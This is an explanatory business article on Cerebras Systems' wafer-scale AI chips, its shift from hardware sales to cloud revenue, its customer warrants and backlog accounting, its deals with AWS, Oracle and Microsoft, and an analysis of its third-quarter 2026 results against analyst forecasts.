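# Cerebras's cloud deal with Microsoft, November 2026

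## What does Cerebras sell, and what is a hyperscaler?

Cerebras Systems is an American company that designs chips for artificial intelligence and builds computers around them. Some customers buy the computers. Others pay to use machines that Cerebras runs, or reach them through another company's cloud service. The chips are unusual mainly for their size. Each takes up almost a whole silicon wafer, a disc about the size of a dinner plate that chip factories normally cut into dozens or hundreds of pieces.

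### Inference, tokens and GPUs

The computers are mostly used for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. An AI company first trains the model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, using a huge amount of data, until the outputs are good. The company pays for training before it has a product to sell, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the product, so the cost of inference grows with use.

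Language models handle text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model typically writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so extra hardware cannot produce a long answer all at once. Engineers therefore measure the speed of inference in tokens per second. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for Codex-Spark, a coding model it launched with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That is more than a page of English every second, far faster than anyone reads. The speed matters more when the user isn't reading along but waiting for a program to write code, test it, find the bug and try again until it finishes.

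Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so operators wire many GPUs together, and data has to travel between them. Cerebras leaves the wafer, the silicon disc that chips are normally cut from, nearly whole, so that more of this traffic stays on one piece of silicon. It calls the result the Wafer-Scale Engine. Cerebras announced the third version in March 2024. This version has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores (small processors that work side by side), and it runs inside a computer system named the CS-3. Whether the approach will stay efficient as models keep growing is an open question, according to *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026), written for the data company S&P Global.

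### Three ways of earning money

Cerebras's oldest business is selling hardware. Organizations that want full control of their data and equipment buy its systems and install them on their own premises. According to *OpenAI's side chip*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies, the early buyers were national laboratories, the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK) and the energy company TotalEnergies. Much larger orders came later from two Abu Dhabi organizations, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

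Cerebras books all the revenue from a system at once, so its hardware revenue can jump in a quarter with a large shipment and fall in the next quarter without one. Hardware revenue fell 23% in the second quarter of 2026. Andrew Feldman, the co-founder and chief executive, attributed the drop to the nature of the hardware business, according to 杨's article *Cerebras大跌！硬件营收意外下滑，“挑战英伟达”之路遇需求波动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Feldman also said the company would keep selling hardware alongside its cloud services.

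For its cloud service, Cerebras installs its own machines in data centers, many of them leased, and customers send their prompts over the internet and pay for what they use or for reserved capacity. In its second-quarter release, which StorageNewsletter (2026) reprinted, Cerebras announced new capacity agreements with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools. It also named as customers the payments company Block, the design software company Figma, the market research service AlphaSense and GSK, which is also a hardware customer. OpenAI is a much larger customer than any of these and has committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity (the industry sizes data centers by the electric power they can draw).

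Cloud revenue comes in over months and years and is steadier than hardware revenue. But Cerebras has to find a building and power first, and it has to pay for machines it would otherwise have sold.

Cerebras also reaches users through other companies' clouds. Its *Prospectus Summary*, part of the document it gave investors before its stock-market listing, lists AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace and IBM's watsonx among these outlets. AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A marketplace is a catalog in which outside suppliers offer their services to a cloud's existing customers, so Microsoft's cloud customers could buy from Cerebras months before the two companies signed a larger deal. According to Sacra's *cerebras systems*, Meta, the owner of Facebook, also chose Cerebras to power a service through which developers use Meta's Llama models.

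Cerebras expects deeper arrangements to begin in 2027. Its systems should be available in the first quarter on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses choose and run AI models. A similar arrangement with Oracle should also start that year, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial daily 证券时报.

Cerebras designs chips, but most of its revenue now comes from running them for others. Its accounts split revenue into only two lines, "hardware" and "cloud and other services", so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from partner clouds. In the first quarter of 2026, hardware brought in $110.6 million and cloud services $82.8 million. By the third quarter, hardware had fallen to $68.9 million and cloud services had risen to $141.9 million, according to figures that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) took from the company's filing.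 Cloud services then made up about two thirds of revenue, up from 30% in early 2025.

### What a hyperscaler is

A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run cloud computing at very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They own or lease data centers around the world and rent out storage, software and computing power to other businesses. Sacra uses the term more broadly, listing Meta and OpenAI under hyperscaler partnerships. Both use enormous amounts of computing, but neither has built its business on renting out a general-purpose cloud. In the narrower sense, the hyperscalers that have signed with Cerebras are AWS, Oracle and Microsoft.

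Hyperscalers attract small chipmakers partly because one hyperscaler can order more capacity than a long list of startups. Distribution may matter even more. A bank that already keeps its data with AWS has a contract, a billing account and a completed security review there. If Bedrock offers Cerebras as an option, the bank can try it without taking on a new supplier, and Cerebras doesn't need to send a salesperson. Cerebras described its partnership with AWS as "global distribution for every startup, AI native, and enterprise company".

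An order from a hyperscaler also gives a supplier credibility with other buyers that its own benchmarks can't, because hyperscalers have plenty of alternatives and employ engineers who can test the supplier's claims in detail. This matters more for Cerebras than for most suppliers because a handful of customers have provided most of its revenue.

The same companies are very hard to sell to. They design their own AI chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units and Microsoft's Maia. They also buy heavily from Nvidia, and their software and their customers' software have been developed around GPUs. An outside supplier's product has to beat both the in-house chip and the Nvidia chip at some particular job, by enough to justify supporting a third kind of hardware.

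Even when Cerebras wins a deal with a hyperscaler, it may get only part of the inference work. In the system that Cerebras and AWS are preparing, Amazon's Trainium 3 chips handle prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, and Cerebras's CS-3 handles decode, in which the model writes the answer token by token. Engineers call this split disaggregated inference. It gives Amazon faster answers while still using Amazon's own chips for prefill.

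### Customer warrants and remaining performance obligations

Two accounting terms come up whenever people discuss Cerebras's deals, and both affect how large a deal looks.

A customer warrant gives a customer the right to buy shares in Cerebras at a fixed price, which in practice has been close to zero. According to Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, G42 received a warrant in December 2025 for 1,857,516 shares at one cent each. G42 used the whole warrant the next month, paying less than $19,000 for stock that Cerebras had valued at $82.02 a share, or about $152 million in total. OpenAI holds a warrant for up to 33.4 million shares, which it earns in stages as the two companies reach agreed milestones.

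US accounting rules (GAAP) treat a warrant given to a customer like a discount, because the customer has in effect paid less for the product. The supplier must subtract the warrant's value from its revenue gradually as the customer makes purchases, a process called amortization. Cerebras also publishes its own figure, core revenue, which adds the amortization back and excludes pass-through revenue, the money customers pay to reimburse Cerebras for data center costs it incurs on their behalf.

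In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras's hardware revenue fell 23% from a year earlier to $54.1 million under GAAP, while its core hardware revenue rose 17% to $82.1 million, according to the report on the company's earnings call in *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026). Of the two adjustments, only the one for warrants can lift core revenue above GAAP revenue, so it accounts for the whole $28 million gap. Cerebras argues that the deduction for warrants involves no cash and doesn't reflect prices or volumes. That is fair, but the stock still has value, and the other shareholders bear the cost because every new share reduces their percentage ownership of the company.

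Remaining performance obligations are revenue that a company has under signed contracts but has not yet earned. The press usually calls this the backlog. If a customer signs up for $30 million of service spread evenly over three years, the supplier has $20 million of remaining performance obligations after the first year. Cerebras had $25.0 billion at the end of March 2026, compared with revenue of $510 million in all of 2025. A significant part of the $25.0 billion came from contracts with OpenAI.

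That number is a poor guide to next year's sales. Cerebras expected to earn about 16% of it, or $4 billion, in the two years to March 2028, another 45% in the two years after that, and the rest later. It also has to build and deliver the capacity before it can count any of the money as sales. The figure may also leave out some business. By August the total was $25.4 billion, and managers said on the earnings call that none of it came from AWS or any other hyperscaler.

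### From founding to the Microsoft deal

Cerebras incorporated in Delaware in April 2016. Its founders are Feldman, Sean Lie, Jean-Philippe Fricker and Michael James. The company spent its first years as a specialist supplier to research institutions and industrial laboratories, and in September 2024 it filed to go public. The plan stalled while regulators looked into the company and investors worried about how much of its revenue came from G42, and Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025.

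Its position then changed quickly. OpenAI signed its capacity agreement in December 2025, and in early 2026 private investors put in another $1 billion at $89.02 a share. Cerebras filed again in April, with what Sacra judged a cleaner story. But *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026), a note by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, listed dependence on a few customers and exposure to geopolitics as risks that the company had still not addressed.

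Cerebras listed on Nasdaq on May 14, 2026, and sold 34.5 million shares at $185 each, more than twice what private investors had paid a few months before. The sale raised $6.4 billion, or $6.2 billion after fees and expenses. Cerebras called it the largest initial public offering ever by a semiconductor company.

On November 12, 2026, Cerebras reported its third-quarter results and disclosed a cloud deal with Microsoft, its third hyperscaler customer after AWS and Oracle. It gave few details. Feldman told analysts that the companies had signed about a month earlier and that revenue should begin to appear in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reports that more details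 are to come in 2027. Core revenue for the quarter was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and the backlog had grown to $26 billion. The shares rose about 17% in after-hours trading.

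## What did Microsoft sign, and how does it compare with Amazon's and Oracle's deals?

Cerebras's earnings release of November 12, 2026 mentioned a cloud deal with "a top three hyperscaler" but did not name Microsoft. The three largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Amazon was already a customer, so the new one was probably Microsoft or Google. Feldman named Microsoft the same day and said the companies had signed the deal in October.

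He expects the first revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, a date he also gave CNBC, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras's fiscal year is the calendar year, so he meant January to March 2027. (Microsoft's first quarter of fiscal 2027 began in July 2026 and ended before the companies signed.) On that timetable, Cerebras's revenue forecast of $310 million to $330 million for the last quarter of 2026 includes nothing from Microsoft.

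Everything known about the deal comes from Cerebras, and most of it from Feldman, its chief executive. He has good reason to talk up a famous customer, but he would face shareholder lawsuits if he invented a contract on an earnings call. It seems safe to believe that the contract exists and that Cerebras expects money from it soon, but it's hard to conclude much more.

### What Cerebras has not disclosed about Microsoft

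Cerebras hasn't disclosed the deal's value or length. It also hasn't said how many megawatts of computing capacity Microsoft will get, who will host the machines, which AI models will run on them, or whether Microsoft received a warrant.

The number of megawatts would be especially useful to know, because OpenAI's deal gives a price to compare it with. OpenAI committed to 750 megawatts in a deal that Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion, or roughly $27 million per megawatt over the life of the contract. At that rate, a "cloud deal" with Microsoft could be worth about $130 million if it were a 5-megawatt trial, or about $1.3 billion if it were a 50-megawatt contract. Microsoft may well pay a different price, since OpenAI ordered in bulk and lent Cerebras $1 billion.

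The phrase is vague even about what Cerebras is selling. In Cerebras's accounts, cloud revenue comes mainly from machines Cerebras runs itself, so the natural reading is that Microsoft will rent capacity in data centers Cerebras owns or leases. Microsoft could use that capacity for its own products or resell it to its cloud customers. But "cloud deal" could also mean a sale of machines to Microsoft's cloud division. Either way, the deal presumably goes beyond Microsoft Marketplace, where Cerebras was already offering its service months earlier.

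The timetable fits renting better than buying. An October signature leaves less than six months until the end of March, which is a short time for Microsoft to install an unfamiliar type of computer in its own buildings and connect it to its own software. Amazon and Cerebras have allowed about a year between announcing their partnership and opening the service. Microsoft could start much sooner on machines that Cerebras has already installed or is about to install. This is only an inference, and a small hardware order could also ship by March.

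How much Cerebras earns from the deal depends partly on who hosts the machines. On the first-quarter earnings call, managers warned that cloud margins would fall for a while because Cerebras was renting capacity from others while it built its own data centers, according to a summary and transcript from the stock research site MarketBeat (2026). If Cerebras hosts the machines for Microsoft, it has to find still more space and power, which Microsoft would otherwise provide.

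### Amazon Web Services

Much more is public about the agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The companies announced their partnership in early 2026, and Cerebras described it as a multi-year effort to bring its fast inference to AWS. On the first-quarter call on June 23, managers said the company had recently signed a definitive agreement to deploy Cerebras systems in AWS data centers, according to MarketBeat. A definitive agreement is the detailed, binding contract that companies sign after settling the main terms.

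AWS will house the Cerebras machines in its own data centers, as IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports. The machines will share the work with Amazon's own Trainium chips.

AWS customers will use the combined system through Amazon Bedrock from the first quarter of 2027, if the launch goes to plan. Cerebras (2026) said in its second-quarter release that splitting the work this way would raise throughput, the total number of tokens a set of machines can produce, by up to five times. That would make the service cheaper to run, but if the figure holds, Amazon could serve the same number of customers with far fewer Cerebras systems. Lower prices might attract enough extra use to make up for this, so Cerebras's sales could rise or fall.

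It is less clear how Amazon will pay. Putting machines in AWS buildings sounds like a hardware sale, in which case Cerebras would book the revenue on delivery. Some of that revenue could arrive before the Bedrock launch, since the machines have to be in place by then. But Cerebras could also keep ownership of the machines and charge Amazon for their use, and the revenue would then come in gradually after the launch.

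Cerebras has not put a value on its Amazon agreement. At the top of its first-quarter release, it valued the OpenAI deal at more than $20 billion and listed the Amazon partnership on the next line without a figure. A young public company would normally advertise a large guaranteed sum from Amazon if it had one. Cerebras does expect Amazon to matter, though. In the warnings to investors at the end of its second-quarter release, it named AWS as one of a few significant customers it depends on, along with OpenAI, G42 and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI.

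### Amazon's warrant

Amazon also has a warrant to buy 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each, but it must meet vesting conditions before it can buy them. Suppliers often tie such conditions to purchases, so a customer can buy more shares as it spends more with the supplier.

Amazon's warrant has a much higher exercise price than the ones Cerebras gave its other large customers. G42 paid one cent a share and OpenAI will pay even less, so their warrants are close to gifts of stock. Amazon would pay about $270 million for all its shares, and it gains only if the market price is above $100. At $185, Cerebras's IPO price, Amazon would gain $85 a share, or about $229 million. At the same price, OpenAI's warrant for up to 33.4 million shares would be worth about $6.2 billion.

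Amazon's warrant is also small relative to the whole company. Cerebras had about 226.5 million shares outstanding in mid-June, according to its first-quarter filing. Amazon's warrant covers the equivalent of 1.2% of that number, and OpenAI's covers almost 15%. Amazon's warrant would therefore dilute other shareholders only slightly and gives Amazon a modest financial reason to favor Cerebras.

The $100 price is slightly above the $89.02 that private investors paid in early 2026 and far below the $185 price in May's public offering. This suggests the companies agreed on the price, or at least a formula for it, before the offering.

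Cerebras will gradually deduct the warrant's cost from its GAAP revenue, as with its other customer warrants. Across all customers, the balance it has yet to deduct rose from $516 million at the end of March to $1.13 billion at the end of June. Cerebras deducted $44 million in between, so it must have added about $657 million of warrants in those three months. It issued new warrants to G42 after March, which explains some of the increase. Amazon's warrant may explain more, but the second-quarter release has no breakdown by customer.

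### Oracle

Cerebras and Oracle announced their plans in October 2026. Oracle's cloud customers should be able to use Cerebras's inference service in 2027, and Sacra lists AI laboratories, businesses and software developers as the intended users. The start date is less specific than Amazon's and could fall at any time in the year.

The plan describes what Oracle's customers will be able to use but not what Oracle will pay for. Two possible arrangements would look almost the same to a customer. Oracle might buy Cerebras systems and install them in its own data centers, as it does with Nvidia's GPUs. Or Cerebras might run the machines while Oracle passes along its customers' requests and keeps part of what they pay.

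If Oracle buys the machines, Cerebras gets paid on delivery, and Oracle has to find the building, the power and enough users. If Cerebras runs them, it pays for everything in advance and could lose money on idle machines if few customers come, unless Oracle has promised a minimum payment.

There is one weak sign that Oracle's deal is a hardware sale. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits and higher costs for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras, particularly in selling hardware, Wheatley reports, but he was talking about the market in general. Cerebras's 2027 accounts may be more useful, because a large sale of machines would make hardware revenue jump.

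### The three agreements side by side

| | Amazon Web Services | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Partnership announced in early 2026; definitive agreement by June 2026 | Plans announced in October 2026 | Signed in October 2026; disclosed on November 12 |
| **What is sold** | Cerebras systems that work with Amazon's Trainium chips; AWS customers use them through Bedrock | Cerebras inference through Oracle's cloud; unclear whether Oracle buys machines or rents capacity | A "cloud deal"; probably rented capacity |
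| **Where it runs** | AWS data centers | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| **Start** | First quarter of 2027 | Some time in 2027 | Revenue expected from the first quarter of 2027 |
| **Disclosed value** | None | None | None |
| **Equity attached** | Warrant for 2,696,678 shares at $100 each | None known | Undisclosed |

If the schedules hold, Amazon's service will launch in the same quarter that Cerebras begins earning revenue from Microsoft. The two arrangements may have little in common. Amazon provides the buildings and uses its own chips for part of the work, while Microsoft may be relying on Cerebras for the whole service.

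### Does the backlog show that the deals are small?

Without deal values, some observers have looked at Cerebras's backlog instead. It was $25.4 billion on June 30. International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) puts it at $26.1 billion by the time of the November results. That $700 million increase looks small for a company that has just added Oracle and Microsoft as customers. Wheatley wrote that it did little to settle concerns that the hyperscaler deals are fairly small.

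The argument fails for Microsoft because Cerebras calculated the $26.1 billion as of September 30, the last day of the quarter, and Microsoft signed in October. The total could not have included the contract, whatever its size. Wheatley reports both dates but doesn't connect them.

It is less certain whether the September backlog includes Oracle's contract. It reportedly doesn't, and the companies announced their plans in October, also after the cutoff. But companies sometimes sign a contract weeks before announcing it, as Cerebras did with Microsoft, so the October date alone doesn't prove that Oracle's contract was signed too late to be counted.

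Cerebras had signed its binding definitive agreement with Amazon by June 23, a week before it calculated its $25.4 billion backlog. Yet managers said in August that none of the backlog came from AWS or any other hyperscaler, so the dates don't explain why Amazon's contract added nothing to it.

This is possible because the backlog includes only purchases a customer has committed to. Cerebras counts revenue from the 750 megawatts that OpenAI must buy, but can't count revenue from another 1,250 megawatts unless OpenAI takes up its option to buy them. Similarly, a contract that fixes prices and technical terms but lets the customer decide later how much to order adds nothing to the backlog until the orders arrive.

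Amazon's agreement was probably of this type, at least in June. The backlog shows that Amazon had not placed a large firm order by the middle of the year, but it is a much weaker guide to how much Amazon will eventually spend. If Bedrock customers went on to use $500 million worth of Cerebras computing over three years, and Amazon had promised no minimum, none of that $500 million would appear in the backlog in advance.

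Cerebras also added more business in the quarter than the $700 million rise in its backlog suggests, because it subtracts revenue from the backlog as it earns it. It earned $210.8 million under standard accounting rules in the third quarter, so it must have added about $900 million. The same calculation for the second quarter gives a little under $600 million. Cerebras rounds its backlog figures, so each result could be off by up to $100 million. Both amounts are larger than Cerebras's revenue for all of 2025, which was $510 million. They look small only next to the OpenAI contract. A new $500 million order would raise a $26 billion backlog by just 2%.

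But some of the $900 million may not come from new orders. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for data center costs such as rent and electricity. According to its first-quarter filing, Cerebras includes these payments in its backlog for the first 250 megawatts of OpenAI's capacity, but not for the other 500 megawatts, because those amounts depend on things it doesn't control. If Cerebras raised its estimate of the costs for the first 250 megawatts, the backlog would grow without any customer ordering more computing.

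Cerebras apparently could meet its 2027 revenue target without any hyperscaler, as long as it delivered on time. In August, before Microsoft signed, chief financial officer Bob Komin said the company planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027, which means at least $2.6 billion based on the 2026 forecast it gave the same day. Cerebras had also estimated, as of the end of March, that it would earn about $4 billion from its existing contracts by March 2028. That is roughly enough to cover the rest of 2026, the 2027 target and a similar pace in early 2028, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the $4 billion includes some reimbursed costs that core revenue excludes. Revenue from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft would then add to the planned total or make up for delays elsewhere.

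Cerebras should publish its December 31 backlog in early 2027, and it will be the first backlog figure that can include Microsoft. If it rises by several billion dollars and Cerebras attributes the increase to Microsoft, the deal is large. A small rise would be harder to interpret, because Microsoft may have signed a contract like Amazon's, which apparently left the quantities to be decided later.

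## How good were the third-quarter results?

Cerebras published its results for July to September 2026 on November 12. Under standard US accounting rules (GAAP), its revenue grew by 55% and it lost $161.2 million. Cerebras also reported adjusted figures, which leave out items it thinks obscure how its main business is doing. On that basis, revenue grew by 70% and the company made $29.8 million. Analysts forecast the adjusted figures, and Cerebras clearly beat those forecasts, but it still loses money on its operations even after the adjustments.

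### From GAAP revenue to core revenue

To get from GAAP revenue to core revenue, Cerebras takes out pass-through revenue and adds back the deduction for customer warrants.

| | Third quarter of 2026, $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 210.8 |
| Minus pass-through revenue | −16.4 |
| Plus warrant amortization | +36.4 |
| **Core revenue** | **230.9** |

(The column adds up to 230.8 because of rounding.)

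Excluding pass-through revenue is easy to defend because Cerebras makes almost nothing on it. In the second quarter, it collected $14.5 million and spent $14.1 million. A customer's rent or electricity bill also has little to do with demand for Cerebras's chips, and leaving it out makes revenue look smaller.

Adding back the warrants has a larger effect than excluding pass-through revenue, and is more debatable. The 55% and 70% growth rates both compare with revenue of $135.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, so the difference between them comes entirely from the adjustments. A stricter measure, which excludes pass-through revenue but still counts the warrants as a cost, puts revenue at $194.4 million, up 43%.

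### Why a warrant reduces revenue

Suppose a customer agrees to pay $100 million for machines and also receives, for almost nothing, a warrant for stock worth $15 million. The customer has in effect paid $85 million for the machines, so GAAP revenue is $85 million. If a second customer gets no warrant but negotiates the price down to $85 million, GAAP revenue is the same, but core revenue is $100 million for the first customer and $85 million for the second.

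Cerebras lists the warrant value it has yet to deduct from revenue as an asset on its balance sheet. At the end of June this was $1.13 billion, and Cerebras classed $168 million of it as current, meaning it expected to deduct that amount within a year. That is about $42 million a quarter, close to the $36.4 million it deducted in the third quarter. The rest will reduce GAAP revenue for years after that.

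Cerebras also calls the deduction "valuation-driven", with some justification. The size of the deduction depends on what the stock was worth when Cerebras granted the warrant. If Cerebras had granted the same warrant just after the public offering instead of a few months before, it would have reduced revenue by far more, even though the machines, invoices and cash would have been the same.

The deduction also varies between quarters, rising from $2.1 million in the first to $44.3 million in the second. Mainly for that reason, GAAP hardware revenue halved between the two quarters while core hardware revenue fell by only about 25%. The GAAP figure was therefore a misleading guide to how much hardware Cerebras was shipping.

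But the stock was part of the deal with customers. If Cerebras had given them $36.4 million in cash rebates instead, no analyst would let it add the money back to revenue. A company that reports this way could raise its core revenue by charging higher prices and returning the difference in stock. There is no evidence that Cerebras does this on purpose, but core revenue alone wouldn't show whether it did.

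In the third quarter the deduction equaled about 16% of core revenue, a substantial discount for a company whose product is supposedly in short supply. Core revenue is still the more useful figure for tracking how much computing Cerebras delivers from quarter to quarter, but it is a poor guide to whether the business makes money because it leaves out part of what Cerebras gave up to win the sales.

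### Which figure compares with the forecasts?

Analysts had expected a loss of 14 cents a share. 24/7 Wall St. compared that forecast with the GAAP loss of 67 cents and reported a miss of 372%. It also compared GAAP revenue of $210.8 million with a forecast of $214.7 million and called the result a narrow miss. In August, Newsquawk's *Cerebras (CBRS) Q2 2026 (USD)* had likewise compared GAAP revenue of $180.1 million with a forecast of $194 million.

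These comparisons mix two measures. The 14-cent forecast was for the adjusted result, as Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) makes fairly clear by giving the expected adjusted loss in dollars: $38.4 million. A GAAP loss of $161.2 million at 67 cents a share implies about 241 million shares. Spread over that many shares, $38.4 million is 16 cents, close to the 14-cent forecast. (Data companies poll different analysts, which could explain the difference.)

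The revenue forecast was for the adjusted figure too. S&P Global (2026) labels its analysts' revenue estimates as non-GAAP, and they were almost the same as Cerebras's own forecast of $214 million to $216 million in core revenue for the quarter. Compared fairly, Cerebras beat both forecasts comfortably, with core revenue of $230.9 million against an expected $214.7 million, and an adjusted profit of 12 cents a share against an expected loss of 14 cents.

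Wheatley rightly warned readers that the 67-cent loss and the 14-cent forecast weren't directly comparable. But he described the 67-cent loss as excluding costs such as stock compensation, when it includes them.

Cerebras calculates its adjusted profit by starting with the GAAP loss of $161.2 million and adding back $155.1 million of stock compensation, the shares it gives employees as part of their pay. It then adds back the $36.4 million for warrants, which brings the result to a profit of $30.3 million. Subtracting the profit on pass-through revenue, probably about $0.5 million, leaves the published $29.8 million.

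Stock compensation is by far the biggest of these items, at $155.1 million, or nearly three quarters of GAAP revenue. It rose from $9.6 million in the first quarter to $377 million in the second, when Cerebras went public. Private companies often promise employees shares that they receive only if the company lists, and when it does, the company records several years' worth of that cost at once. That probably explains most of the jump, and some of the effect may have carried over into the third quarter, in which case the normal level is lower than the third-quarter figure. It won't fall to zero, because engineers accept shares in place of a higher salary, so a profit figure that excludes all stock compensation leaves out a good part of the payroll.

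### Where the profit came from

Even with those costs excluded, Cerebras lost money selling computers and computing, so its profit came from elsewhere. Wheatley gives the adjusted operating margin as minus 14%, better than the minus 24% Cerebras had forecast. Operating margin is the profit or loss from the business, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. On revenue of $230.9 million, the loss was about $32 million.

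Other published figures give the same result. *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), from the Chinese business news organization 第一财经, gives operating expenses of $266.2 million and a GAAP gross margin of 20%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the machines and running the service. Twenty percent of revenue is about $42 million, and subtracting the operating expenses leaves an operating loss of about $224 million. After the same adjustments for stock compensation, warrants and pass-through revenue, the loss is about $33 million, or 14% of core revenue.

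Cerebras had an operating loss of about $33 million but a profit of about $30 million, so about $63 million must have come from outside its operations. Most of that was probably interest. Cerebras held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, largely from its public offering. At 4% a year, that money would earn about $86 million a quarter. Cerebras also had about $20 million of non-cash interest expense in the second quarter, apparently on its loan from OpenAI. A similar expense in the third quarter would reduce net interest income to about $66 million.

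In the second quarter, Cerebras reported an adjusted operating margin of minus 16%, or a loss of about $34 million, and $27 million of other income. On those figures, its adjusted loss was about $7 million. The operating loss barely changed in the third quarter, while other income more than doubled. The public offering closed in mid-May, so the third quarter was the first in which Cerebras earned a full quarter's interest on the proceeds, which accounts for nearly all of the move from loss to profit.

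Cerebras beat its own operating forecast, which implied a loss of about $52 million. Its adjusted profit was a surprise, as Reuters said, and exceeded analysts' expectations by $68 million. If analysts had built the company's forecast into their estimates, better operations explain about $19 million of that difference. The other $49 million or so came from non-operating income that analysts had apparently underestimated.

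This income should shrink as Cerebras spends the money. In the second quarter it paid $417 million for property and equipment, and it still has far more data center capacity to build.

### Hardware and cloud

Over the first three quarters of 2026 cloud revenue grew quickly and then more slowly, while hardware revenue fell and recovered a little.

| $ million unless marked | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
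|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP hardware revenue | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Core hardware revenue | 111.6 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| GAAP cloud revenue | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Core cloud revenue | 79.8 | 127.7 | 144.9 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | about 36–40% (estimate) |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |

GAAP cloud revenue rose 265% from a year earlier, while hardware revenue fell 29%, or 11% on the core measure. But core cloud revenue grew only 13% from the second quarter to the third, down from 60% growth the quarter before, as Cerebras fell behind in bringing data centers online.

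Hardware also explains why revenue beat the forecasts. Analysts had expected core hardware revenue of $64.6 million, according to 第一财经, and it was $86.0 million, $21.4 million more. Total core revenue beat its forecast by only $16.2 million. Unless the two forecasts came from very different groups of analysts, cloud revenue must have fallen about $5 million short. The miss is small, but the cloud business is supposed to produce most of Cerebras's growth.

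The core gross margin on cloud services had already fallen before the third quarter, from 53% in the first quarter to 42% in the second, as managers had warned in June. Cerebras was renting back data center capacity it had deployed with an existing client. Komin, the chief financial officer, expected this to reduce the cloud margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Cerebras aims for a gross margin of at least 60% in the long run.

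The core margin on hardware fell less, from 42% to 39%. The GAAP margin fell from 41% to 2%, because the deduction for warrants eliminated nearly all the profit. Cerebras sold $82.1 million of hardware that quarter by its own measure, but its gross profit on those sales was about $1 million after counting the stock it gave customers and employees.

第一财经 describes Cerebras's company-wide GAAP gross margin of 20% in the third quarter as far below the 35.7% analysts expected. This may be another mismatched comparison, since the analysts' figure is much closer to the core margin of 38% to 40% that Cerebras had forecast. Adjusting the GAAP margin for warrants and pass-through items raises it to about 34%. If stock compensation for the employees who build and run the machines was $5 million to $15 million, which is a guess, adding it back would put the core margin between 36% and 40%. On that estimate,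 Cerebras either met its forecast or narrowly missed it.

证券时报 reports that the cloud margin rose sharply in the third quarter while the hardware margin came under pressure. But Cerebras's total GAAP gross profit was about $42 million, so unless the company lost money on hardware, its cloud margin was at most about 30%. The cloud margin had been 49% in the first quarter.

### Can hardware sales double in one quarter?

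Cerebras expects core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, above the $271.2 million analysts had expected. It also raised its full-year 2026 forecast from $880 million to $890 million up to $940 million to $960 million, an increase of $65 million at the midpoint. About $16 million of that increase came from the better third quarter, and the rest depends on the fourth.

Most of the extra revenue would have to come from hardware. In a note, the investment bank Morgan Stanley attributed the forecast to strong hardware sales and said cloud deployments for a large customer were behind schedule, according to 智通财经's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026). If core cloud revenue stays near $145 million, hardware has to bring in $165 million to $185 million, roughly double the third quarter's $86.0 million. The midpoint of that range is more than Cerebras's total revenue of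 about $171 million in the last quarter of 2025.

This plan differs from the one Cerebras described in June, when it expected hardware revenue to fall as more of its business moved to the cloud, according to Quartr's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. Kansal reported that analysts at the time expected cloud services to provide about two thirds of 2026 revenue. With cloud revenue flat in the fourth quarter, the share would be only a little over half.

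The forecast doubling is more believable than it sounds. Hardware customers order in advance, and Cerebras gave its forecast when the quarter was almost half over, so managers should have known which machines they were due to ship. The company's forecasts have also been cautious so far. In both the second and third quarters, core revenue was about $16 million above its forecast, measured from the midpoint when it gave a range.

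The main risk is timing, because hardware revenue is very uneven. If one big shipment slips from late December to early January, Cerebras could miss its fourth-quarter target even if no customer cancels. For the same reason, one good quarter wouldn't show that revenue will stay at that level.

证券时报 reports that the adjusted operating result should be close to break-even in the fourth quarter. A rough calculation supports this. At the middle of the forecast range, core revenue would be about $89 million higher than in the third quarter. If hardware's core gross margin stays at about 39%, that would add roughly $35 million of gross profit. This is about enough to offset the third quarter's operating loss if other expenses don't grow.

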